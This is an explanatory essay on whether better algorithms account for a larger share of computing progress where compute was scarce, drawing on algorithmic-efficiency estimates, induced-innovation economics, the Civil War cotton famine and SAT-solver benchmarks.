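# Do algorithms account for more of the progress where compute was scarce?

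## What does it mean to credit algorithms with a share of progress?

Computers solve problems faster than they once did for two broad reasons. Researchers have found better algorithms, the step-by-step procedures a program follows, which reach the same answer in fewer steps. Programs can also run more steps, because engineers build faster machines and people buy more of them. In a small literature that began a little over a decade ago, researchers have tried to work out how much of the improvement in a given field came from each source.

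The estimates differ widely. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, surveyed fields that included chess programs and SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true), and estimated the gains from algorithms at roughly 50 to 100% of the gains from hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. Estimates also vary widely within image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, credited algorithms with 71% of the progress between AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and the later network ResNeXt-101. They credited algorithms with 25% of the progress from ResNeXt-101 to its successor, BiT-L.

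Algorithms may account for a large share of progress mainly where compute was scarce. Testing this takes care, because their share can change even if they improve at the same rate.

### The share and how to compute it

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used for a task, whether the task is training a model or solving a single problem. Compute growth is the factor by which compute rises over a period, from both faster hardware and higher spending. Hardware gain is the speed-up from newer machines with the algorithm and spending held fixed. Algorithmic gain is the factor by which a newer algorithm cuts the compute needed to reach the same result.

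In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) give a clean example of an algorithmic gain. They trained a series of networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations.

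Gains like these multiply, which is why a share has to use logarithms. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a White House advisory report on a production-planning benchmark that ran 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. Dividing 43,000 by 43 million would credit algorithms with a tenth of one percent, which is absurd. Counting doublings works better. A factor of 43,000 is about 15 doublings and a factor of 1,000 is about 10, so algorithms supplied some 61% of them. In general, with G_A for the algorithmic gain and G_C for compute growth:

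Algorithmic share = ln(G_A) / (ln(G_A) + ln(G_C))

Where a study reports only the hardware gain, that figure replaces G_C. This substitution can change the algorithmic share considerably, because the share depends on compute growth as well as algorithmic progress. Suppose that algorithms in some field became 50 times more efficient. If compute grew 20-fold over the same years, the algorithmic share is 3.91 / (3.91 + 3.00), or 57%. If compute grew a million-fold, the same algorithmic gain gives a share of 3.91 / (3.91 + 13.82), or 22%.

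The same pattern appears in real figures. Hernandez and Brown compare their factor of 44 with an 11-fold hardware gain over the same seven years, and they also mention that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They also report a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems (planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers), on which commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) of a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain from 2012 to 2023, alongside compute growth of seven orders of magnitude. The formula gives the following shares for these figures.

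| Case | Algorithmic gain | Set beside | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning, 15 years | 43,000 | hardware gain of 1,000 | 61% |
| Mixed-integer problems, 21 years | about 680,000 | hardware gain of 1,500 | 65% |
| AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44 | hardware gain of 11 | 61% |
| The same | 44 | compute growth of 300,000 | 23% |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000 | compute growth of about 10 million | 38% |

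Every share above 60% in the table has a hardware gain in the denominator, and both of the lower ones have compute growth. Some of the disagreement between fields therefore comes from using different denominators. A hardware gain is the right comparison for explaining why a fixed task became cheaper. Compute growth suits explaining how the best systems got so much better, because it also includes their builders' much higher spending.

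The 23% figure needs caution because it combines algorithmic gains on a small image-recognition task with compute growth in the largest AI training runs, over periods that differ by a year. Hernandez and Brown estimate that "effective" compute, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic gain, rose 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018. That implies a 25-fold algorithmic gain and a share of 20%, so the mismatch in dates makes little difference. A weakness of the mixed-integer figure is that Bixby, who designed the benchmark, was chief executive of a company that sells one of the solvers.

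The formula also rests on assumptions that are seldom tested against data. It multiplies compute and algorithms together, so doubling one is worth the same at any level of the other. In the LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the image-recognition paper, one of the paper's authors conceded that their model assumes the two are substitutes and that the data had not led them to this assumption. The author expected some complementarity, but thought it would be noticeable only at extreme ratios of one to the other. If that guess is wrong, and better algorithms are worth little without more compute, then dividing the credit between them has no clear meaning.

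The formula also omits data. Erdil and Besiroglu split the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Epoch AI's summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, gives the result as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% larger datasets. If data is left out, the algorithmic share rises to about half.

Many studies infer the algorithmic gain instead of measuring it directly. The usual method is to estimate how much capability should have risen from compute alone and attribute the remainder to algorithms, so the remainder also includes anything else that improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method with the way economists estimate total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of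 AI progress* argues that for recent language models most of the remainder may come from better training data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is probably the wrong name.

### What scarcity could have to do with it

Compute is scarce when it limits what researchers can do. Scarcity takes several forms, which need not occur together. A field can have a small budget, with few operations per problem or per training run compared with other fields or later years. Its compute can grow slowly, whatever the size of its budget. Each operation can also be expensive. A laboratory that owns a very large machine and rarely replaces it has a large budget but slow growth. A company under export controls may pay a high price for chips but still buy many of them. Early image recognition had small budgets by later standards, at a time when the largest AI training runs were growing very fast.

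The same algorithmic gain makes up a larger share of progress where computing power grew more slowly. In the five fields covered by *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, computing power has grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990. Over thirty years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 16,000 and the higher rate by about 470 billion. A 1,000-fold algorithmic gain over the same period would be a 42% share in the slowest-growing field and a 20% share in the fastest. This difference follows from the formula alone and doesn't imply that scarcity made anyone more inventive.

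Induced innovation is economists' hypothesis that a change in the relative price or supply of an input changes what researchers work on, for example by leading them to look for ways to use less of it. Applied to computing, the hypothesis is that researchers who are short of compute work harder on algorithms and make larger gains. The most obvious cause would be a high price for compute, though a small fixed budget might have the same effect.

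Small compute budgets can also have the opposite effect, making the gains from algorithms look smaller. The claim of scale dependence is that some algorithms save little compute at small scale and a great deal at large scale. A field that runs only small experiments may therefore record modest gains from ideas that would have saved much more compute on a bigger machine.

The share cannot distinguish these claims, but the algorithmic gain per year can help. If only the arithmetic claim holds, fields with little compute should improve their algorithms about as fast as fields with a lot. Inducement implies that fields with little compute improve faster, and scale dependence implies that they improve more slowly, at least as measured on their own problems. Both effects could be present and roughly cancel, so similar rates of improvement would be weak evidence against either.

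### Gains that change with scale

Epoch AI's essay explains scale dependence with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. An ordinary, scale-invariant improvement shifts the line left by the same distance everywhere, so it reduces the compute every developer needs by the same factor, whatever their budget. A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so the horizontal gap between the old and new lines widens as compute grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model to many AI systems, makes the same distinction in terms of how much capability a better algorithm adds at a fixed budget. This gain is the same for small and large budgets if progress is scale-invariant, but may be much greater for large budgets if progress is scale-dependent.

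*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) sorts real innovations this way, into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. Multi-query attention, a change to language models that saves memory, is compute-dependent. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers in 2019 tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits were not immediately apparent. It became important once models grew. Layer normalization, a compute-independent technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in common use.

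A short derivation shows how the size of such a gain depends on compute. Developers track a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Part of the loss is irreducible, because the data are partly unpredictable, and the rest tends to fall as a power of compute. Let the old method's reducible loss at compute C be a·C^(-α) and the new method's be b·C^(-β). To match the new method, the old one needs some larger amount of compute C′ for which

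a·C′^(-α) = b·C^(-β)

Solving for C′ gives (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α), and dividing by C gives the algorithmic gain:

G(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α - 1)

The gain is constant when the exponents are equal, because C drops out, and it grows with scale when β is larger than α. At β/α = 1.2 the exponent on C is 0.2, so even with no further invention, each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and a million-fold rise multiplies it by about 16. Gundlach and colleagues compared two generations of language model and fitted exponents with a ratio nearer 1.4, whereas Ho and colleagues had judged changes in the exponents to be negligible.

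The formula above takes C to be the new method's compute, but Gundlach and colleagues index the gain by the old method's compute, and the difference can cause confusion. On their convention the exponent is 1 - α/β, and the same two curves give a gain that grows about 1.5 times for each tenfold rise in the old method's compute.

The formula also permits a gain smaller than 1. The two curves cross where C equals (b/a)^(1/(β - α)), and at any budget below that point the steeper new method does worse than the old one. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt performance at small scale but would help at large scale. A group that tried one on a small budget would have good reason to discard it. Small budgets might therefore hide a gain entirely, not just understate it.

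When algorithmic gains depend on scale, their measured share of progress depends on the amount of compute used in the comparison. The forum post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two tests of this. The first runs an old chess program on its original hardware and finds how little compute a modern program needs to beat it. The second runs the modern program on modern hardware and finds how much compute the old program needs to win. In the post's hypothetical example, the modern program could win with 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old program could need 10,000 times the new machine's. The algorithmic gain would be 100 by the first test and 10,000 by the second. If the hardware gain were 1,000, the algorithmic share would be 40% or 57%. The post attributes the gap to software that is better adapted to bigger computers, which it distinguishes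 from software that is simply better.

The same thing happens in the worked example of a 50-fold gain beside million-fold compute growth. If the 50-fold gain was measured at the old, small budget and β/α is 1.2, the gain at the new budget is about 790-fold, and the algorithms' share rises from 22% to 33%. The formula counts the additional 11 points as algorithmic progress, even though they come from running the same algorithm on more compute.

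Algorithms can account for a large share of progress even when the gain from them is small. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for language models trained with about 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, against a 32-fold hardware gain over ten years. For a small user whose spending stays fixed, that gives algorithms a 46% share. At the frontier compute budgets of 2023, they extrapolate an algorithmic gain of about 3,360-fold, but compute grew ten-million-fold, so the share is only 33%. Anyone who looked only at the shares would conclude that algorithms did more for the small user. The frontier gain is a long and uncertain extrapolation, but even with a sizeable error in it, the frontier would still have the larger gain and the smaller share.

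### Who has proposed the idea

Nobody appears to have set out and defended, as a general rule, the scarcity hypothesis that algorithms take a larger share of progress where compute is scarce. Related remarks appear in several literatures, usually in passing. Erdil and Besiroglu note that algorithms mattered more in the early years of modern image recognition and compute more in the later ones. Budgets were also small in the early years, but Erdil and Besiroglu offer the observation as a caveat to an average, not as part of a theory of scarcity. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, urged more effort to measure notable progress made with smaller amounts of compute, and observed that academic institutions often make such contributions.

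The plainest arguments for inducement come from the debate over American export controls on chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hardware constraints "forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficiency-driven approaches". It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the firms hit by controls spent more on research and filed more patents, but that study covers chipmakers, so it is little evidence about algorithms. In the debate over whether governments should cap training compute, a similar argument is that researchers who know they will never get a bigger machine might look for different, more compute-efficient methods than researchers who expect twice the compute next year.

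Others have tied algorithmic progress to abundance. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes OpenAI's summary of the 44-fold result, which describes algorithms outpacing hardware in "AI tasks with high levels of recent investment". High investment makes it unlikely that compute was scarce in the sense of a small budget, though it could still have been scarce in the sense of a high price.

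The Overcoming Bias essay goes further and proposes that hardware growth drives algorithmic gains. It starts from the coincidence that the two have improved at similar rates, even though large companies make hardware and many small groups of specialists make algorithms. Perhaps there are always plenty of decent ideas, and better hardware lets researchers explore more of them. Or perhaps people already knew of better algorithms that had too much overhead for small machines, which is a form of scale dependence. If hardware growth does drive algorithmic gains, those gains should slow when hardware growth slows, which is hard to reconcile with inducement.

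Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examines the first of these mechanisms in modern AI. Researchers need compute to develop and validate new algorithms as well as for final training runs, and this research compute may also be scarce. Barnett catalogued innovations in openly published frontier models, estimated how much compute each took to develop, and examined how many could have been developed under various compute caps. On this view, a shortage gives researchers a stronger reason to save compute but also makes it harder for them to learn how.

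## Why might costly compute lead researchers to better algorithms?

Long before anyone bought compute, economists argued that shortages direct invention. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that economises on whatever has become expensive. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce and expensive. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, recounts a similar argument about the spinning jenny and two other British machines, which cut the labour needed to make cotton cloth. They spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where they saved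 less money.

According to economists, whether this hypothesis of induced innovation holds depends on how easily other inputs can replace scarce labour or compute.

### Salter's objection

In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter objected that firms want to cut their total costs and have no reason to care which input the saving comes from. A competitive firm buys each input until the last unit is worth what it costs, so at the margin all inputs are equally good value. If a laboratory spends $10 million on compute and $10 million on programmers, an algorithm that cuts its compute bill by a tenth saves $1 million, and so does a tool that cuts its programming bill by a tenth. On Salter's argument, more expensive compute gives the laboratory a reason to cut costs, but no special reason to do so through better algorithms.

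Charles Kennedy offered a way round this in 1964. He assumed that faster progress in saving one input means slower progress in saving another. If compute makes up a share s of total cost, and research cuts the compute needed by a% and the labour needed by b%, costs fall by roughly s·a + (1 - s)·b percent. The best mix of savings favours the input with the larger share of cost. When compute is 80% of cost, a 1% saving in compute cuts costs four times as much as a 1% saving in labour.

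On this account, a higher price redirects research toward an input only if it also raises that input's share of cost, and it may not. If the price of compute doubles and users cut their use by 20%, they spend 60% more on it. If they cut their use by 60%, they spend 20% less, and compute becomes a less attractive target for research.

Paul Samuelson worked out the long-run behaviour of this model in 1965. Where inputs are hard to replace, a rise in one input's share of costs attracts research that brings that share back down, until the shares stabilise. The weakness of these models is that they rest on a trade-off Kennedy simply assumed. Nobody in them pays for research or profits from it, as William Nordhaus complained in 1973, so they cannot explain why anyone would invent anything.

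### The price effect and the market-size effect

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, filled this gap by modelling inventors who choose projects for profit. His model has two inputs, which here are compute and skilled labour, each with its own tools. An inventor pays a fixed cost to design a new tool, holds a permanent patent on it and sells it at a monopoly price. Inventors therefore design tools for whichever input offers the larger profit.

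Two opposing effects determine that profit. When compute is scarce, goods made with it become expensive, so a tool that helps to make them earns more. This price effect favours research on the scarce input. But sales of a tool used with compute are also proportional to the amount of compute available, and this market-size effect favours research on the abundant input.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, decides which force is stronger. It measures how readily users replace one input with the other: when the price of compute rises by 1% relative to labour, they reduce their use of compute relative to labour by about σ%. Below 1 the inputs are complements and above 1 they are substitutes. Let C be the supply of compute, L the supply of skilled labour, and A the quality of compute's technology relative to labour's. The profit from improving compute's technology, relative to the profit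 from improving labour's, is then proportional to

(A·C/L)^(-1/σ) · (C/L)

The first factor is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. Inventors move towards the more profitable side until this ratio equals the relative cost of the two kinds of research, which the model treats as constant. Solving for A gives

A ∝ (C/L)^(σ - 1)

Shortages of compute lead to better algorithms only if researchers have difficulty replacing compute with other inputs, meaning that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. At σ = 0.5, a fourfold fall in compute doubles the relative quality of the technology that uses it, since (1/4)^(-0.5) is 2. At σ = 2, the same fall cuts relative quality to a quarter. At σ = 1, the effects of compute's higher price and smaller market cancel, so relative quality doesn't change. There are few estimates of σ for AI laboratories, and they disagree.

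The algorithmic gain closely matches this kind of technology. An algorithm that needs half as many operations makes each operation do twice as much, so economists would say that it augments compute. However, the model's A is a ratio, and it can double because algorithms improved or because inventors stopped building tools for programmers. Only the improvement in algorithms would show up as an algorithmic gain.

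A technology that augments an input is not necessarily biased towards it. A technology is biased towards compute if, at given quantities of compute and labour, it raises the value of an extra operation relative to an extra hour of labour. A technology that augments compute does this only when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, is above 1. When σ is below 1, it is biased towards labour instead. For example, if a laboratory can do little with extra operations unless it also hires more people, a breakthrough in efficiency will raise its demand for people relative to operations.

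The table shows what the model implies for a fourfold fall in compute, with the supply of labour unchanged.

| σ | Compute's relative technology | Relative price of compute before technology responds | Relative price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | doubles | 16 times higher | 8 times higher |
| 1 | does not change | 4 times higher | 4 times higher |
| 2 | falls to a quarter | 2 times higher | back to where it began |
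| 3 | falls to a sixteenth | 1.6 times higher | a quarter of where it began |

The response of technology halves the relative price of compute at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, inventors improve the technology for using compute, so users need less compute. At σ = 2, inventors neglect that technology and users switch to labour. Both responses are biased against compute, but only the first includes better algorithms. A fall in demand for compute after a shortage is therefore not evidence that anyone has found a better algorithm.

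Better algorithms also make up for only part of the lost compute. At σ = 0.5, if a field's compute falls to a quarter and its algorithms become twice as efficient, it has half the effective compute it had before. Algorithms would make up for the whole loss only if the inputs could not replace each other at all.

The formula describes technology's long-run level. After a single fall in compute, A rises to a new level and stays there, so compute-saving research is unusually fast only during the adjustment. The model therefore doesn't predict that a field with a permanently small budget will improve its algorithms faster forever. Slower growth in compute, however, has a continuing effect. Suppose compute per researcher grows 100-fold in one field and a million-fold in another, with σ at 0.5 in both. Compute's technology falls behind labour's by a factor of 10 in the first field and 1,000 in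 the second, so the slow-growing field keeps gaining on the other for as long as the difference in growth lasts.

In the basic version of Acemoglu's model, inventors pay for research with ordinary output, so a shortage of compute does not make research itself harder. That assumption fits poorly in fields where researchers need compute to test their ideas. In another version, past work on an input makes further work on it easier. This makes the response larger, but its direction still depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

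### When a shortage produces more innovation overall

A model of which input attracts research does not show whether a shortage increases total progress. Acemoglu addressed that question in his 2010 paper, again with labour as the scarce input, though he notes that the mathematics applies to any input. He calls a technology strongly labour saving if an advance in it lowers the marginal product of labour (the extra output from one more worker), and strongly labour complementary if an advance raises it. Labour scarcity encourages advances in labour-saving technology and discourages advances in complementary technology.

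Inventors compare the value of an advance with its cost, so labour scarcity encourages an advance if it is worth more when there are fewer workers. But scarcity also leaves fewer people to use a new technology and makes firms less profitable, which discourages invention. In most standard models of economic growth, the discouragement outweighs the encouragement because the models assume that technology makes workers more productive at the margin.

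In one of his examples, scarcity leads to more advanced technology. A minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5, and employment falls by almost half, from 1/64 to 1/125 of a unit. An index of how far production has shifted from labour to capital rises from 0.75 to 0.80, a modest advance compared with the loss of labour. Total output can rise or fall, depending on how much of production relies on the inventors' goods. The example also connects two meanings of scarcity, since under fairly ordinary conditions an imposed high price has the same effect on technology as a smaller supply.

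For a technology that augments the scarce input itself, as a more efficient algorithm augments compute, the condition is demanding. With two inputs and constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), the advance is strongly compute saving only if

(spending on compute) / (spending on the other input) < (1 - σ)/σ

If σ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the condition can never hold. At σ = 0.5, it holds when spending on compute is less than spending on the other input, and at σ = 0.8 only when it is less than a quarter as much. A shortage also raises the spending ratio when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, losing three quarters of the compute quadruples the ratio before technology changes. A mild shortage can therefore encourage research into efficiency where a severe one discourages it, because once compute is the main bottleneck, an algorithm that doubles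 the value of each operation is worth most to whoever has the most operations.

Acemoglu finds that technology is more likely to save labour in models where machines take over tasks that people used to do. The counterpart in computing is an algorithm that removes the need for compute, such as a formula that directly gives an answer that a program used to search for. Once researchers have such an algorithm, extra operations add little.

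Epoch AI's graph of capability against the logarithm of compute can be used to sort algorithms by this criterion. An improvement that shifts the whole line to the left leaves the value of another doubling of compute unchanged, so it is neither compute-saving nor complementary. One that makes the line steeper raises that value and is complementary. One that raises the low end of the line and flattens the rest is compute-saving. If people pay for capability in this sense, scarcity should encourage algorithms that help most at small compute budgets and discourage scale-dependent ones, which help most at large budgets. A compute-poor field would then have two reasons to lack scale-dependent algorithms, since its researchers could not see the gains and would have had little use for them.

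Whether an advance counts as compute saving depends on the unit of output. If output is measured by the reduction in a model's prediction error, even an ordinary shift to the left counts as compute saving, because the error is then closer to its floor and extra operations reduce it by less. Researchers who compare algorithms can rarely measure output in money, as economists usually can.

Acemoglu also distinguishes inventing a better technology from choosing a different one. Suppose every firm has access to the same methods and picks the most profitable. American firms short of labour might then install machines that British firms don't, but the machines are not an advance, because they would have reduced net output in Britain. Similarly, a laboratory with few processors may choose an algorithm that saves compute, even though a laboratory with more processors knows about it and has good reason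 not to use it. A method counts as an algorithmic gain only if it is more efficient than the best one already known.

### Tests on farms, energy and cotton

The best-known early test is a 1970 paper by Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan, which compared agriculture in the United States and Japan from 1880 to 1960. American farmers had plentiful land and expensive labour, and they mechanised, which let each worker farm more land. Japanese farmers had little land and plentiful labour, and they turned to fertiliser and crop varieties that responded well to it, which raised the yield per hectare. Hayami and Ruttan also compared the ratios of inputs farmers used with relative prices within each country, and found, for example, that farmers used more fertiliser per hectare as it became cheaper relative to land.

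Ordinary substitution would produce the same pattern, since farmers buy more of whatever gets cheaper even without new inventions. Hayami and Ruttan argued that the changes were too large for substitution to explain and must reflect new technology. Their inference is indirect, and in 1993 Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode re-examined the American evidence and disputed Hayami and Ruttan's account of it. The contrast between the two countries still fits Hicks's idea, but the countries also differ in climate, crops and institutions, so comparing them is a weak test of it.

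Energy research allows a more direct test, because economists can count patents. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors at the time. Higher prices and more useful existing knowledge both had strong positive effects on energy-saving invention. The effect of existing knowledge complicates any comparison between areas of computing, because a field's large algorithmic gains may have come from many unexploited ideas, with the shortage of compute only a coincidence.

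How long a shortage lasts also matters. Popp (1998) estimated the effect of new technology on energy use in 13 energy-intensive industries and simulated a 10% energy tax. In the simulation, firms at first saved more energy by switching to other inputs than through new inventions. In the long run, inventions saved much more because research accumulates. By analogy, a laboratory facing a brief shortage of compute would mostly run smaller jobs, and only a lasting shortage would give researchers time to develop new algorithms.

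Higher prices can redirect research without speeding it up. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) studied air conditioners and water heaters and found that energy prices changed the direction of innovation for some products but had no effect on its overall rate. Redirection has limits because inventors have particular skills. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that very few inventors patent both clean and dirty energy technologies. They still estimated that raising natural gas prices by the social cost of carbon (the estimated damage that emissions do) would increase clean patenting overall by about a third.

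The cotton industry is the clearest natural experiment, because the shortage was sudden and came from outside the industry. In 1860 British mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and India's share of British cotton imports rose to 74% in 1862. Indian cotton was dirtier than American cotton, and its small seeds clung to the fibre. The standard American machine for removing seeds cut up the fibres.

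Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, collected British patents from 1855 to 1876 and sorted those for preparing and spinning cotton into 22 types of technology. Three types dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton by removing seeds, opening up compressed fibres and cleaning out dirt. Before the American Civil War, these made up about 4 to 6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Relative to the other 19 types, patenting in the three roughly tripled.

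The machines also changed in practice. One large manufacturer had made no cotton gins (machines that remove seeds) before the war, then went through four designs in about four years. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, and between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–1868. The evidence on patent quality is less secure. More of the patents that inventors later paid to renew were for the three types, but this result loses statistical significance under his most conservative test.

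When American cotton became scarce, British inventors learned to use Indian cotton, which had become relatively abundant. The market-size effect implies this response when two inputs are close substitutes. An existing estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two kinds of cotton is 1.96, and Hanlon's estimates are above 5.5, though he had too few years of data for them to be precise. All are well above 1, the point at which researchers start to favor the abundant input.

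Prices moved as the model implies they should at such values. Indian cotton became much cheaper relative to American cotton at the start of the war. From October 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above its pre-war level into the 1870s, even though Indian cotton remained far more plentiful than before. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but their relative prices mostly stayed low. Neither country supplied enough cotton to make designing machines for it worthwhile. Similarly, a small field of computing could have too little compute to run the methods that large users develop, and be too small a market for anyone to develop methods for it.

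Hanlon acknowledges that machine makers who switched to producing equipment for Indian cotton may have found improvements through doing the work, rather than by pursuing profit. The two explanations are also hard to separate in computing, since researchers who have spent years on small machines may get good at using them whatever compute costs.

The cotton study is therefore good evidence that a shortage redirects invention, but not that inventors find ways to use less of the scarce input. Whether a compute shortage would lead to better algorithms depends on what researchers can use instead of compute. A team that can easily substitute expert knowledge, better data or a cheaper kind of processor might work on those instead. Only a team with no good alternative would be likely to concentrate on algorithms that use compute more efficiently.

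### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

Much of the research on algorithms takes place in universities, where incentives differ from those of a machine maker in Lancashire. Academics earn credit for publishing new ideas and setting records, and many never see a bill for the compute they use. If a field rewards the best result regardless of how much compute it took, its researchers may ignore efficiency even when compute is expensive. A fixed allocation on a shared machine can still make them care about efficiency, because they cannot buy a larger allocation. Salter's objection is also weaker when allocations are fixed, because researchers cannot use money saved on salaries to get more compute.

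Algorithms are also easy to copy. Cotton inventors could patent a machine and sell it, but researchers who publish an algorithm give most of its value away. Acemoglu shows that his condition still holds in an economy where each firm's technology adds to shared knowledge, so free copying does not rule the mechanism out. But copying makes comparisons between fields harder to interpret, because a field with little compute can adopt an algorithm developed in a field with more compute, and the gain then appears in the first field's record. Something similar may have happened with cotton. British firms supplied textile machinery worldwide, and Hanlon suggests that the main beneficiaries of the wartime inventions may have been spinners in Japan, China, continental Europe and India.

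The most serious difference is that compute has been getting cheaper almost everywhere for decades. Habakkuk's American manufacturers faced persistently high wages, and many people in the cotton trade expected the loss of American supplies to outlast the war because they doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. Those expectations made new machines worth investing in. People who want to run a large computation, however, have usually been able to expect a lower price within a few years. If the price halves every two years, so does the money that an efficient algorithm saves on a task of fixed size, and waiting two years cuts the cost as much as an algorithm that was twice as efficient would.

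Because compute prices fell, only a weaker comparison is available, between fields where compute grew quickly and fields where it grew slowly. If algorithms improved faster each year where compute grew slowly, that would be evidence that costly compute led researchers to better algorithms, but only after accounting for how many people worked on the algorithms and how many good ideas were already available to them.

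## Did SAT solvers improve through algorithms because their compute budgets were small?

SAT solving is a useful field to examine first because researchers have run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Compute budgets have also been small. In the main event of the field's annual competition, each program gets one processor core and 5,000 seconds per problem.

The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, is to find out whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Formulas for solvers consist of clauses, and each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Here is a formula with three clauses:

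(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

If a is true, (not a or c) requires c to be true, and (not b or not c) then requires b to be false. That choice satisfies every clause. The only other solution makes b true and the other two variables false. Adding the clauses (not a or b) and (a or not b), which force a and b to be equal, would leave no solution. Engineers use such formulas to check, for example, whether two circuit designs can ever give different outputs. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations of values, so trying them all soon becomes impossible.

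### From backtracking to learning from conflicts

In the early 1990s, DPLL was the main method for solving SAT completely, which includes proving that a formula has no solution. Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland developed it in the early 1960s. A DPLL solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. If all of them are false, the solver has reached a conflict, and it goes back and reverses its latest guess.

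Suppose a large formula includes these clauses:

(not a or not d or e)
(not a or not e or f)
(not d or not e or not f)

The solver guesses that a, b, c and d are true, in that order. Because a and d are true, e must be true, and because a and e are true, f must be true. But d, e and f cannot all be true, so this is a conflict, and the guesses about b and c are irrelevant to it. A DPLL solver makes d false and carries on. If that also fails, it changes c, tries d again and runs into the same conflict. With 20 irrelevant guesses between a and d, it could repeat the conflict about a million times.

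Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, avoids the repetition. The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Here, f followed from a and e, and e followed from a and d, so a and d cannot both be true. The solver adds the clause (not a or not d) to the formula, drops its guesses about b and c, and returns to the point where it had guessed only a. The new clause immediately makes d false, and the solver never tries a and d together again.

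GRASP, a solver from 1996, introduced clause learning, which reduced the number of steps in the search. In 2001, Chaff made this approach much faster by reducing the work in each step. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) describe the changes in *The SAT Museum*. GRASP chose each guess by looking for the one that would satisfy the most clauses, which took a lot of work. Chaff used a rule that needed less computation. It also monitored only two alternatives in each clause, since a clause cannot force anything while two of its alternatives remain open.

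### Old solvers on new machines

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared old solvers on a new machine with new solvers on an old one. The old machine, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and the new one, from 2019, had processors with a base speed of 2.6 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems from competitions in 2009 and 2012. The table shows how many problems each solver solved in the revised experiment.

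| Solver | On the 1999 machine | On the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |

On average, the old solvers solved 91 problems on the new machine, and the new solvers solved 92 on the old machine. Better algorithms therefore helped about as much as the faster machine, which puts the algorithmic share of the progress at about 50%.

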